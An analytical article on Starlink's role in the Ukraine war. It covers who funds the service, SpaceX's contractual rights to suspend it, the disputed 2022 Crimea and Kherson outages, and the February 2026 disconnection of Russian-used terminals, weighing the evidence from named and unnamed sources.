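SpaceX provided the first batch of terminals in 2022, and donors including Poland, the United States and Germany sent more. By April 2025, Ukraine had received over 50,000, according to Ukrainian government posts that Reuters cites. Poland had bought about half of them and was paying for their subscriptions. It had spent about $89 million, or roughly $3,600 per terminal.

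In October 2022, Musk expected SpaceX to have spent $100 million on Ukraine by the end of the year, and he complained about the company's share of the cost. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon for funding, and in mid-October Musk wrote that the company "cannot fund the existing system indefinitely". The next day he reversed himself and promised to keep paying for the Ukrainian government's service.

In June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, but neither side disclosed the terms. The research firm Quilty Space put the value of the Pentagon's continuing agreement at $537 million, but Reuters could not determine whether SpaceX was still covering any of the cost.

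These payments affect who has grounds to complain when the service stops. When SpaceX provided the service for free, Ukraine could appeal to Musk's goodwill but had few rights to enforce. A paid contract gives the customer rights, but the customer may be a Polish ministry or the Pentagon rather than the Ukrainian unit using the dish. If SpaceX disconnects a drone on a Polish-funded account, the pilot may have no contract with the company.

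Ukraine has also tried to buy service for itself. In August 2025 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency announced in *Ukraine* (2025) that the US State Department had approved a possible sale, worth up to $150 million, to extend service for Ukraine's Starlink terminals. The agency handles Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government normally buys from a company and resells to a foreign government, so Ukraine would still be buying through the US government rather than directly from SpaceX.

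According to the agency, the sale would help Ukraine conduct "self-defense and regional security missions". This shows that the US government knowingly approved military use of terminals that it called Starlink, not Starshield. The notice does not mention strike drones, so it does not show approval for using the terminals on them. It also does not prove that a contract was signed.

Ukraine also uses Starshield, which SpaceX's share prospectus describes as a dedicated network designed "specifically for United States Government customers", as quoted in Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Ukraine is not such a customer, so it presumably needs a US agency's agreement to use the network, regardless of who pays. Germany reportedly pays, but nine US senators wrote in October 2026 that they understood the US Space Force to administer the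 contracts for at least some of the services. Their letter appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector General Investigation* (2026).

Musk has said that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems. That may be true of the satellites the Pentagon has bought outright. But Reuters explains that Starshield's communications service also runs over SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Ownership of the hardware therefore does not determine who is allowed to slow down a Ukrainian account.

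### Who may suspend service

SpaceX has broad rights against an ordinary customer. The equivalent rules for Ukraine's military service are mostly unknown.

| Document | Who may suspend | Grounds | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink's US terms | SpaceX | Breach of the terms; a request from a government agency; illegal activity; technical or security problems; missing licences; unpaid bills; convenience | None, except "proper notice" for convenience; 24 days from the invoice to pay a bill | A written complaint, then binding arbitration after 60 days |
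| SpaceX's federal price list | SpaceX | The same terms, except where federal rules override them | The same, with the same exception | Federal rules on contract disputes |
| Pentagon agreement of 2023 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Proposed military sale of 2025 | Not in the public notice | Not in the public notice | Not in the public notice | Not in the public notice |
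| Starshield contracts for Ukraine | Disputed | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

SpaceX's published terms allow it to suspend a customer because of a government "request", which need not be a court order or any other formal command. The clause does not specify which country's government may ask. SpaceX would be within its rights to disconnect a terminal because it judged that the user had broken the rules, or because an official had telephoned to ask for it.

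The terms are less clear about slowing a service down. SpaceX promises at least a month's notice of changes that make a customer materially worse off, and a new speed cap looks like such a change. But the company can suspend "all or a portion" of an account without notice if the customer breaks the rules. SpaceX imposed the October cap without warning, and Musk described it as enforcement of the company's terms. If the published terms applied, SpaceX would have had to give notice of a change of plan, but not of enforcement.

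Ukraine could hardly defend itself by arguing that SpaceX had tolerated armed drones for years. Under the terms, the company keeps its right to punish a breach even if it ignored earlier ones, unless an authorised representative waives that right in writing. Musk's accusation might fail if SpaceX gave Ukraine such a waiver or set different rules in a separate contract, but no such document is public.

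An appeal would also come too late to help a drone crew. The customer must send a written complaint and wait 60 days before starting arbitration, but the October restrictions lasted less than two weeks. SpaceX limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous six months, so someone who paid $100 a month and won could recover at most $600. It also warns that the service is unsuitable for "mission-critical" uses.

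The account holder, however, must compensate SpaceX for claims arising from any use of the account, which is a potentially large liability. If the family of someone killed in a drone strike sued SpaceX, the company could try to pass the cost on to the volunteer or ministry named on the account. The federal price list removes this obligation for US government buyers because federal law forbids them from accepting open-ended obligations of this kind.

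These are the US terms, and the rules for a terminal in Ukraine may differ. Under Starlink's German terms, for example, customers contract with an Irish subsidiary. Volunteers and governments in many countries supplied Ukraine's terminals, so two terminals in the same trench could be covered by different contracts.

Starshield is harder to assess. Musk says that the US government decides its limits, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pointed to the service's terms (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that the decision lies with SpaceX. Any of these accounts could be consistent with the contract, which might reserve changes to the Space Force, let SpaceX enforce its own usage rules, or allow both. The nine senators wrote that Ukraine's service arrangement had included unlimited speeds.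 The cap may have breached the contract if it guaranteed those speeds, but SpaceX may have been free to withdraw them if it had only provided them in practice.

DeLauro and McCollum (2026), senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, asked Hegseth on 19 October who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. On 27 October the Pentagon's inspector general told the nine senators that the Air Force was better placed to answer their questions, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). The reply is consistent with the senators' account of the contracts, because the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force.

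In another letter, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) on 13 November, senior members told Musk that SpaceX had still not explained the contractual basis for the restrictions. They told the company to preserve its contracts for Ukraine, including any provisions on speed, permitted uses, geofencing, suspension, notice and the authority to make changes. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX needed permission to impose the cap or could have refused a government order to impose it.

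Even the full contracts would show only who had the right to restrict the service, and someone without that right may have given the order. The senators therefore also demanded that SpaceX keep its network logs, records of configuration changes, the names of the people who authorised those changes, and its communications with the White House.

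## Crimea and Kherson in 2022: what witnesses say happened

SpaceX has not published the records that would probably show what it did to Ukraine's connections in the autumn of 2022. The evidence comes from participants and people who heard from them, most of whom spoke a year or more later. They describe two episodes. In mid-September, Ukrainian naval drones lost their connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. Around the end of the month, Ukrainian troops lost theirs during an offensive in the Kherson region.

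### The raid on Sevastopol

The earliest account of the Crimea episode is Musk's own, relayed by Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group. In October 2022 Bremmer told clients about a conversation with Musk in late September. According to Institute of Mass Information's *Elon Musk blocks Ukraine from using Starlink in Crimea*, Musk told Bremmer that Ukraine's defence ministry had asked him to activate Starlink in Crimea and that he had refused because of the risk of escalation. Lifeboat Foundation's *Elon Musk denies blocking Starlink over Crimea* quotes Musk's response that "nobody should trust Bremmer". His most specific denial concerned Bremmer's separate claim that he had recently talked with Vladimir Putin. Fortune (2022) reported that Musk said he had spoken to Putin only once, about 18 months earlier, and that the subject was space.

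A more dramatic version appeared in September 2023 in a biography by Walter Isaacson, who had shadowed Musk for two years. Lyngaas's *'How am I in this war?'* first reported the book's account for CNN, saying that Musk had secretly ordered his engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast and that the Ukrainian drones "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". In the passage that Snopes quotes, Isaacson wrote that Musk decided this during the evening and night of the attack, and that the order applied within 100 km of the coast.

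Musk objected the same day. He wrote that SpaceX had not deactivated anything, because Starlink had never been active in those areas. He said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate it "all the way to Sevastopol", the fleet's home port.

Isaacson then corrected himself in two posts, which Darcy quotes in *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*. In the first, he wrote that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea when it did not. In the second, he said he had mistakenly believed that Musk first made the policy on the night of the attack, but that Musk "now says that the policy had been implemented earlier". CNN also amended its story. In the new version, Lyngaas (2023) wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers "not to turn on" the network.

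In his correction, Isaacson was repeating what Musk now told him, so it doesn't independently confirm Musk's version. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports that Musk texted Isaacson about the excerpt before the correction and thanked him publicly afterwards. Bremmer's note is better support because, although Musk was also its source, it draws on a conversation within two weeks of the raid, when Musk had no book to rebut.

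The Ukrainians who ran the operation described it in Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (January 2024). On the night of 16 to 17 September 2022, the head of Ukraine's security service (the SBU), the commander of the navy and Fedorov watched from a bunker as a group of explosive boats headed for Sevastopol. Some sank or blew up on the way. Five, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, were 70 km from the frigate *Admiral Makarov*, an hour to an hour and a half away, when their Starlink connection failed. A member of the team said Musk had disabled it. Fedorov pleaded with Musk without success, and only two boats returned to base.

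Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU general who led the mission, gave Shuster (2026) more details on the record two years later for *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine*. He said the boats had travelled for about seven hours and were some 40 nautical miles (74 km) from the target when the first one lost its connection. His team thought the boat might be faulty, so they sent two more to the same spot. Those boats also lost their connections "as soon as they crossed a certain line".

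| Who | When they spoke | What happened to the coverage | How they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, as Bremmer tells it | October 2022 | Ukraine asked for it in Crimea and Musk refused | Bremmer's talk with Musk in late September 2022 |
| Isaacson's book | September 2023 | Musk had it switched off that night | Conversations with Musk |
| Musk | September 2023 | It was never on, and he refused an emergency request | Made the decision |
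| Isaacson's correction | September 2023 | An earlier policy excluded Crimea, and Musk reaffirmed it that night | Musk's later explanation |
| Operation team | January 2024 | It failed 70 km out because Musk disabled it | Watched from the bunker |
| Lukashevych | February 2026 | Three boats lost it at the same line, about 74 km out | Led the mission |

### Would a hidden geofence explain it?

The witnesses agree that Ukraine sent explosive drones towards Sevastopol and steered them over Starlink, that the link did not work near Crimea, and that Musk would not provide it when Ukrainians asked. The dates also fit. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* noted that neither Musk nor the book excerpt dated the request, but Publishers Lunch reports that Isaacson had advertised his story as "one tense Friday night", and 16 September 2022 was a Friday. Isaacson's six "submarines" are presumably the Ukrainians'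 surface boats, which sit very low in the water.

The accounts conflict on whether SpaceX changed anything while the boats were at sea. The Ukrainian team's evidence that it did is weaker than it sounds, because from a bunker in Kyiv they could see that the boats had stopped responding, but not whether SpaceX had caused it. Ukrainska Pravda's article is inconsistent, blaming the failure in one place on Musk disabling the satellites and in another on his "refusal to enable" them.

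Lukashevych believes that someone turned the boats off, yet his description fits a geofence better. If SpaceX had shut down the whole approach to Sevastopol at once, the boats following the leader would probably have failed at the same moment, wherever they were. Instead they kept their connection until they reached the place where the first one had lost it. The numbers fit too. If three of the five boats crossed the line, two stayed on the near side, where the crew could still steer them, and two is how many came home. (This is a reconstruction. Neither article says which boats returned.)

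Kyrylo Budanov, who was outside the SBU as head of Ukrainian military intelligence at the time, also doubted that anyone had switched the service off. He said in September 2023 that Starlink "did not work for a certain period of time near Crimea" and that his people had realised at once that there was no coverage (Pennington and Lyngaas, *Starlink in use on ‘all front lines,’ Ukraine spy chief says*). He added that he was not sure Musk had pressed "some mythical buttons" (Obozrevatel, *The entire front line depends on it*, 2023). Budanov had a reason to be polite to a supplier his troops depended on, but his agency was using its own equipment near Crimea, so he was not just repeating Musk.

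Two details count against a geofence that was already in place. First, Lukashevych said that before the raid, two undercover SBU agents tested a terminal on a commercial ship from Constanta in Romania, past Crimea, to Poti in Georgia, and it "worked perfectly". If the ship entered the area where the boats later failed, SpaceX must have changed the coverage between the test and the raid. But a straight course between those ports passes roughly 100 km south of Crimea, so the ship could have stayed outside the boundary the whole way, in which case the test would not have detected an existing geofence.

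After Isaacson's correction, the Washington Post wrote that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began. Sevastopol is on that coast, so a boat 70 km from the harbour would have been at least 30 km inside that zone. At 50 km/h it would have needed more than half an hour to travel those 30 km, and it should have lost its link at the start of that stretch rather than at the end. So either the zone was smaller than 100 km or SpaceX imposed it after the boats had entered the area. The first seems more likely, because 100 km is the sort of round figure people give in conversation, while the Ukrainian distances are the same in two accounts.

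A geofence that the crews did not know about would therefore explain most of the testimony, but not when SpaceX set it. Service that was "already disabled" may have been active earlier, rather than "never activated". If SpaceX had covered the area in the summer and withdrawn coverage in early September, Musk's statement that it deactivated nothing would be true only of the night of the attack.

This amounted to a cut in service for the crews, although Musk saw it as a deliberate refusal. The New York Times, as quoted by Snopes, interpreted his reply as effectively admitting that he had chosen to prevent the attack.

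Musk complained that nobody had warned SpaceX. Ukraine could have avoided the surprise by asking the company in advance where coverage ended, but asking whether Starlink worked outside Sevastopol harbour would have more or less disclosed the target. The SBU sent agents on a cargo ship to find out instead.

### Musk's reasons and Ukraine's answer

Musk's main reason for refusing, which he gave in September 2023, was that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". He said the obvious aim of the request was to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor. In the book he compared the plan to a "mini-Pearl Harbor", and he told Fedorov that Ukraine was "going too far and inviting strategic defeat".

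The reason was a fear of nuclear war. *Elon Musk at war in Ukraine* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Isaacson as writing that Musk saw "a non-trivial possibility" of one, with Starlink partly to blame. A few weeks earlier, the Russian ambassador had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would cross a red line and could bring a nuclear response. Musk repeated the argument in February 2023, when he posted that SpaceX would not enable escalation "that may lead to WW3" (Fortune, 2023).

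A former White House staffer told Reuters that American intelligence and security officials also feared Putin would act on his threats. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, saw another motive. He telephoned Musk in October 2022 to keep the service running, and later told Farrow that Musk seemed nervous about how Russia viewed Starlink and was looking for a way to placate it (*Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, 2023). A senior defence official said that on the same call Musk mentioned a "great conversation with Putin". Musk denies having discussed the war with Putin, but Bremmer had independently reported that he had, so the denial is hard to accept at face value.

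Four days after his first posts, Musk said at the All-In Summit that American sanctions barred SpaceX from turning on Starlink in Crimea without government approval. He said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn it on, but received none. On the Ukrainian side, people in the bunker recalled American officials telling them that SpaceX was a private company that they could not pressure. If both recollections are right, Musk was waiting for instructions from American officials who thought the decision was his.

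The sanctions argument seems to have come later than the others. Bremmer's note, Musk's first posts and the quoted parts of the book mention only escalation. A legal ban would have been the easiest excuse for Musk to give Fedorov that night, but Isaacson's account of their messages doesn't mention one.

Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with naval drones six weeks later, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons then or after the many strikes that followed. That doesn't prove Musk's fear was foolish at the time. But he clearly overestimated the September raid, which might have damaged a few ships but could not have sunk most of a fleet. The five boats carried 108 kg of TNT each, or 540 kg in total. Lukashevych, under his call sign "Hunter", told Ukrainska Pravda that his team knew a drone could not sink a large ship and hoped to put one out of action for long repairs.

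Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelenskyy, replied that the ships Musk had spared went on to fire Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, killing civilians, including children. Ships based at Sevastopol did launch such missiles, as Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* points out. Podolyak's point is fair, since refusing had victims too, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The attack would probably have damaged one or two ships, so the harm was whatever those ships fired before Ukraine could hit them by other means, which took six weeks for the *Admiral Makarov*. Musk does seem to have sincerely feared escalation, though whether such reasons could justify a company's veto is a separate question. He gave that fear as his reason to both Bremmer and Isaacson, and the former White House staffer told Reuters that Musk shared the officials'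 worry at the time.

### How Ukraine rebuilt its naval drones

The idea for the boats that failed in September was only three months old. Lukashevych had seen a Starlink terminal on a large cargo drone and wondered whether a boat could use one too. In June 2022 his team fitted an ordinary boat with an outboard motor and a terminal and raced it around a reservoir. By July they were sending boats on test runs of 200 to 300 km.

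The SBU and the navy learned a lot about navigation, hulls and communications from the two boats that came back from the September raid. The team decided that no future boat should depend on a single link. Ukraine attacked again on the night of 28 to 29 October with seven naval drones and nine aerial ones, according to the Kyiv Independent. Once the boats were inside the harbour, Russian jamming knocked out their satellite navigation and most of their communications, and the operators steered them using what Ukrainska Pravda calls a direct optical channel. One boat struck the *Admiral Makarov* and destroyed half of its engines, the newspaper reports. The operators also attacked a minesweeper, the *Ivan Golubets*.

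Over the next year the SBU enlarged the warhead from 108 to 850 kg, more than all five September boats had carried together. The newest model in early 2024 had three interconnected communication systems, and a set of communications equipment cost more than $300,000. A second or third channel helps if the enemy jams a signal or the provider refuses service, which may be why Ukraine was willing to spend so much.

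Ukraine also tried to defeat the geofence. Lukashevych told Shuster that by the start of 2023 the SBU had "hacked the positioning system on the Starlinks" so that Musk could not shut them off whenever he liked. He did not explain how. If the hack worked, the boundary must have depended at least partly on the position that each terminal reported, because a false position would not help a terminal in a cell that no beam covered. However, Lukashevych has an interest in making SpaceX's control look weak, and the company has had years to respond. *Starlink Limits Ukraine’s Maritime Drones At Time Of New Russian Threat* (Naval News, February 2023) was already warning that new restrictions might stop Ukraine from using its boats. Ukrainians also tried radio networks that pass a signal from node to node, but Shuster writes that nothing came close to Starlink.

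The later boats did serious damage, whatever mixture of links they used. The SBU says its drones hit 11 vessels in 2022 and 2023. According to Charter97 (2025), prototypes hit four, the Sea Baby model five, and a faster boat called Mamai two, one of them a landing ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk. The SBU also used the Sea Baby against the Crimean bridge in July 2023. Military intelligence had its own boat, the Magura V5, which sank the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in February 2024. The Georgetown Security Studies Review credits the Magura with destroying eight warships and damaging six within a year of its appearance. The Snake Island Institute estimates that Russia has lost the use of over 20% of its Black Sea Fleet.

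Many of these figures come from Ukraine, which carried out the attacks, and "hit" can mean anything from a hole to a sinking. Russia disputes some of the claims. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025) reports that the Russian defence ministry denied any damage after Ukraine announced a strike on a submarine at Novorossiysk in December 2025. The fleet's retreat is easier to check. The SBU says Russia began moving the fleet's headquarters from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk in late 2023. RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea* argues that only uncrewed vessels could have held the fleet back, although Carnegie Politika also credits long-range missiles, which did not need a Starlink dish.

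The first boats had no link other than Starlink, so Musk's refusal delayed the naval campaign by about six weeks and made the boats harder to stop. *Ukraine rolled back Crimea's air defenses*, a repost on Lucorg, describes Starlink as working well over Crimea more recently, so SpaceX seems to have moved the boundary at some point.

### The Kherson shutdown

On 7 October 2022, the *Financial Times* reported that Starlink terminals had been failing as Ukrainian troops advanced. According to Panfilovych, in *FT*, a senior official described a "catastrophic" loss of communications in the preceding weeks, with the worst disruption in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Reuters later recounted that Musk would not explain the failures and wrote that events on the battlefield were "classified". Some terminals started working again within hours of the story, most noticeably in southern Kherson.

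A signals soldier named Mykola later told Farrow, "We crossed this border and the Starlink stopped working." Units could not reach one another, and commanders had to drive towards the fighting to get within radio range. Another Ukrainian recalled a dozen calls from people who had lost their connection and had to retreat. American and Ukrainian officials told Farrow they believed SpaceX had geofenced the area.

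Roman Sinicyn, who co-ordinated supplies for a Ukrainian charity, said the Starlink blackouts were in places Ukraine had retaken so recently that it had not yet announced their recapture. He thought Starlink was blocking service there to keep Russian forces off the network, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine defenders reported outages of Starlink devices on frontline*. On this view, SpaceX's map was out of date, and better co-ordination with the army would have fixed the problem.

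In July 2025 Reuters published a much more serious account. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. One of them remembered Nicolls telling colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and their hexagonal cells went dark on the company's internal map. The order also affected parts of Donetsk province. The three said coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia.

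That last claim separates the Reuters report from Sinicyn's theory. If SpaceX had been serving the occupied areas, someone had to cut off the service. Troops would have lost their connection without anyone giving an order only if they had advanced into areas SpaceX had never served. A Ukrainian drone commander told Shuster that the same thing happened in August 2024, when Ukrainian forces crossed into Russia's Kursk region and their terminals stopped working at the border.

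At the front, surveillance drones lost their links and artillery units that relied on Starlink struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, east of the city of Kherson. "The encirclement stalled entirely," the official said. Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson, so the lasting effects would be the escape of Russian soldiers and any Ukrainian deaths in the meantime. An army also has an incentive to blame a failed manoeuvre on somebody else's satellites, and neither source could know whether the encirclement would have worked with Starlink.

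A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not specify any error or answer Reuters's detailed questions. Musk did not reply. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive* quotes a post Musk wrote in March 2025, before the report appeared. In it, he said "We would never do such a thing" and that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine. The second statement is a promise about the future rather than an account of what happened in 2022.

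By Musk's own account, in Crimea he declined to extend Starlink to a place that had never had it, for one attack with one kind of weapon. He argued that SpaceX had not switched anything off and that agreeing would have made it an active participant. If Reuters is right, in Kherson he ordered a working service cut off from an army in the middle of an offensive. That order would have affected much more than drone strikes, including radio operators reporting casualties and commanders trying to call back their battalions. Musk could not defend it by saying that doing nothing was the neutral course, because doing nothing would have left the terminals on.

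Musk's motive is less certain than the order itself. The three insiders believed he feared a nuclear response to Ukraine's advance, but they based this on concerns he expressed later. One of them dated the shutdown to 30 September, the day Putin declared Kherson and three other regions part of Russia. The other two could say only that it happened around then. On 21 September, Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territory was in danger. The timing makes the nuclear explanation more plausible, though the insider who gave the exact date may have misremembered it because 30 September was already well known.

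### How much the testimony can prove

Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist in the Kherson region, told Reuters on the record that the outage lasted several hours. Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert who was also in the south, remembered several days without a connection. They may have been in different places or thinking of different outages. Newspapers reported the blackout at the time, so the disagreement doesn't cast doubt on it, but "the Kherson shutdown" may refer to several events. On 7 October, the Financial Times' sources were already describing weeks of trouble, so an order given on 30 September can't explain all of it.

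None of the soldiers could tell why the connection had failed. Tsirkun said, "When we started to proceed there was not a connection", which fits an order from Musk, an old geofence or a block on Russian users equally well. More accounts like his would not show whether Musk gave an order. The claim that he did rests on three people whom Reuters does not name.

Three sources are better than one, and their account includes a named engineer, a remark, a number of terminals and a description of the map, any of which SpaceX could have contradicted. Reuters also interviewed more than three dozen people for its wider investigation. But "familiar with the command" could describe someone who was in the room or someone who read a message afterwards, so readers can't tell whether all three heard the order or two of them heard about it from the third. Readers also can't judge what grievances the three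 might hold. It would be reasonable to believe that SpaceX deliberately cut coverage and that the instruction came from Musk, with some doubt about Musk's role and much more about his reasons.

By contrast, the main witnesses in the Crimea case are named, and both sides say that Musk declined to provide the link, even though they have every reason to disagree. The Ukrainian version, however, comes from a small group of people. Lukashevych was a source for both the 2024 and the 2026 articles. Euromaidan Press' *UP* presented the story as proof that Musk had cut the connection, but it relied on Ukrainska Pravda's witnesses rather than new ones. The test voyage would be the best evidence of a change in coverage, though it first appeared in print more than three years after the raid.

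Better evidence probably still exists. Fedorov and Musk exchanged text messages that night, and Isaacson, who says he was in touch with Musk as events unfolded, may have kept messages too. A message in which Musk described the Crimean boundary before the boats reached it would largely settle whether he switched anything off that night. For Kherson, a copy of the coverage map dated before the order would show whether those cells had ever had service.

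## The February 2026 block on Russian terminals

In early February 2026, SpaceX disconnected the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine without the company's permission. The evidence is better than for Crimea or Kherson because Ukraine's defence minister announced that he had asked for help, Musk confirmed the first restrictions, and soldiers on both sides described the effects within hours. This time, the provider used its veto against one warring government's forces at the request of the other.

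### How Russian drones came to carry Starlink

SpaceX has never sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2023 smugglers were bringing in terminals through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). Volunteers passed them on to front-line units, though the Russian defence ministry never formally approved the terminals. Jamestown Foundation cites investigators who found that importers used false customs declarations and activated whole batches through accounts registered abroad. SpaceX's records therefore presumably listed terminals used by Russian troops under customers from other countries.

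Russian units first used Starlink terminals to send video from reconnaissance drones to command posts, where officers watched it and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. They still had no cheap way to hit a lorry moving 50 km behind the front. Meduza reports that they tried fitting strike drones with mobile modems and Ukrainian SIM cards, until Ukraine began disabling SIM cards that moved too fast, an earlier form of the speed cap used on Starlink.

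In the autumn of 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubicon began mounting Starlink terminals on the plywood Molniya drone. *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (Malenko, 2026) cites Ukrainian military estimates of $500 to $800 for the drone and $300 to $500 for the terminal, so the pair cost at most $1,300. In January 2026, Rubicon's pilots used them to hit lorries, fuel tankers and a locomotive on and around the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad, between 26 and more than 70 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The developers also added a charge that would destroy the terminal if Ukraine shot the drone down.

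On 15 January Beskrestnov, who became an adviser to the defence minister later that month, reported the first Starlink terminal on a BM-35, a larger and faster strike drone. He put its range at up to 500 km. A Russian blogger claimed that BM-35s spent more than four hours over Kyiv on 26 January.

The evidence that Russia used Starlink to guide Shaheds, the long-range attack drones it launches by the hundred, is weaker. Beskrestnov thought Starlink had probably guided some of them, but the Institute for the Study of War found no significant evidence that Russia had done this at scale.

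Mykhailo Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January, said these drones were hard to stop because they flew low, resisted jamming, and had a pilot controlling them in real time from far away. A pilot can follow a moving lorry that a drone flying to programmed coordinates would miss. Starlink's coverage also gave Russia an advantage. As the military analyst Ryan points out, Starlink did not work inside Russia, which limited Ukraine's drones there, while Russian drones over Ukraine faced no comparable limit.

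These drones had a human in the loop, but Rubicon's own footage from January includes a strike on a bus. Live video therefore limits how a weapon is used only as far as the person watching is willing to show restraint.

### From request to disconnection

Ukraine had known about the smuggled terminals for about two years. In February 2024 Fedorov said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones. According to Meduza, the Ukrainian army had many more unverified terminals than the Russian army, so a general shutdown would have hurt Ukraine more. SpaceX could already disconnect terminals, but it lacked a list of which ones to spare, and only Ukraine could compile that.

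The trade site DroneXL dates Fedorov's first contact with SpaceX to 26 January 2026. The next day, Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* calls this attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign, but it is not clear that Starlink was involved. Beskrestnov thought the drones had used either Starlink or a mesh network, in which each drone relays the signal to the next until it reaches the pilot.

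The speed cap was in force by 31 January, but reports of the threshold differ. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* cites a preliminary figure of 75 km/h, while DroneXL (2026) gives a range of 75 to 90 km/h. Meduza reports that a terminal rebooted after exceeding 90 km/h for two minutes. If so, a drone flying at 150 km/h could cover five kilometres before its terminal rebooted.

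On 1 February, when the cap was already in effect, drones struck a bus carrying miners near Ternivka and killed at least 12 people. The Jamestown Foundation lists this among the attacks that may have used Starlink. Beskrestnov attributed it to Shahed drones using a mesh network. If he was right, SpaceX could not have prevented the attack by restricting Starlink.

The Ukrainian cabinet adopted the whitelist on 2 February. Civilians had to visit a government service centre with their identity documents and all their terminals, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*. Meduza explains that the in-person requirement was meant to stop collaborators from registering terminals remotely for the Russian army. Firms could apply online from 3 February, and soldiers registered through DELTA, the army's battlefield software. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink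 terminals* (2026) reports that Fedorov assured soldiers they did not have to sign their private terminals over to their units. Fear of having to do so had hampered earlier attempts.

Russian military channels began reporting mass failures on the evening of 4 February. The next day Fedorov announced that the first group of approved Ukrainian terminals was working and the Russian ones were not. SpaceX had taken about five days from the first contact to impose the cap and ten to enforce the whitelist. DroneXL notes that a 2024 effort by SpaceX and the Pentagon against the same smuggled terminals took months. So an operator can quickly block one army's terminals in a war zone, at least when the other army supplies a list of its own.

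### What changed for Russian forces

The clearest effect was on strikes far behind the front. An officer of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that Molniya drones had been flying up to 50 km, almost reaching Pavlohrad, but that such strikes had practically stopped, according to Free Russia Forum's *After Starlink Shutdown for Russia, Number of Its Recon Drones* (2026). The Insider found that Rubicon, which liked to advertise its successes, posted no videos of deep strikes in the following weeks. Rubicon kept posting about attacks along the front but stopped giving their locations.

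SpaceX cut off the whole front at once, so there was no connected sector to compare against. The next best comparison is between weapons that needed Starlink and weapons that did not. Long-range Molniya flights disappeared, while Russia kept attacking with glide bombs, fibre-optic drones and Shaheds on mesh networks. A Ukrainian spokesman reported more glide bombs on the southern front. Bad weather or a pause to regroup would probably have reduced several kinds of attack together, so this pattern suggests that the block was the main reason the Molniya flights stopped.

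The figures for the overall effect are much weaker, and they measure different things. A Ukrainian military spokesman told Malenko that drone attacks in the south had fallen by as much as 15%, but added that the weather had changed and Russian forces were regrouping at the same time. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the loss of effectiveness near the front at 20 to 40%. In *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, Adams reports a Ukrainian drone operator's guess that the Russians had lost half of their capacity for attack.

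Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week, according to The Insider. This drop does not show that the block reduced the fighting. The Insider puts the daily average for January and February at about 180, so 1 February was unusually violent, and the count returned to normal more than two days before the mass disconnection.

Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% from 4 February and stayed low, citing the internet analyst Doug Madory and data from the web company Cloudflare. The drop confirms the date of the block, but its size is puzzling. If Ukraine had far more terminals than Russia and nearly all of Ukraine's stayed connected, Russian users would have had to produce about three quarters of the traffic before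 the block. Perhaps many more Ukrainian terminals lost service than officials admitted. Or SpaceX may have changed the internet addresses it assigned to approved terminals, so that Cloudflare no longer counted them as Ukrainian.

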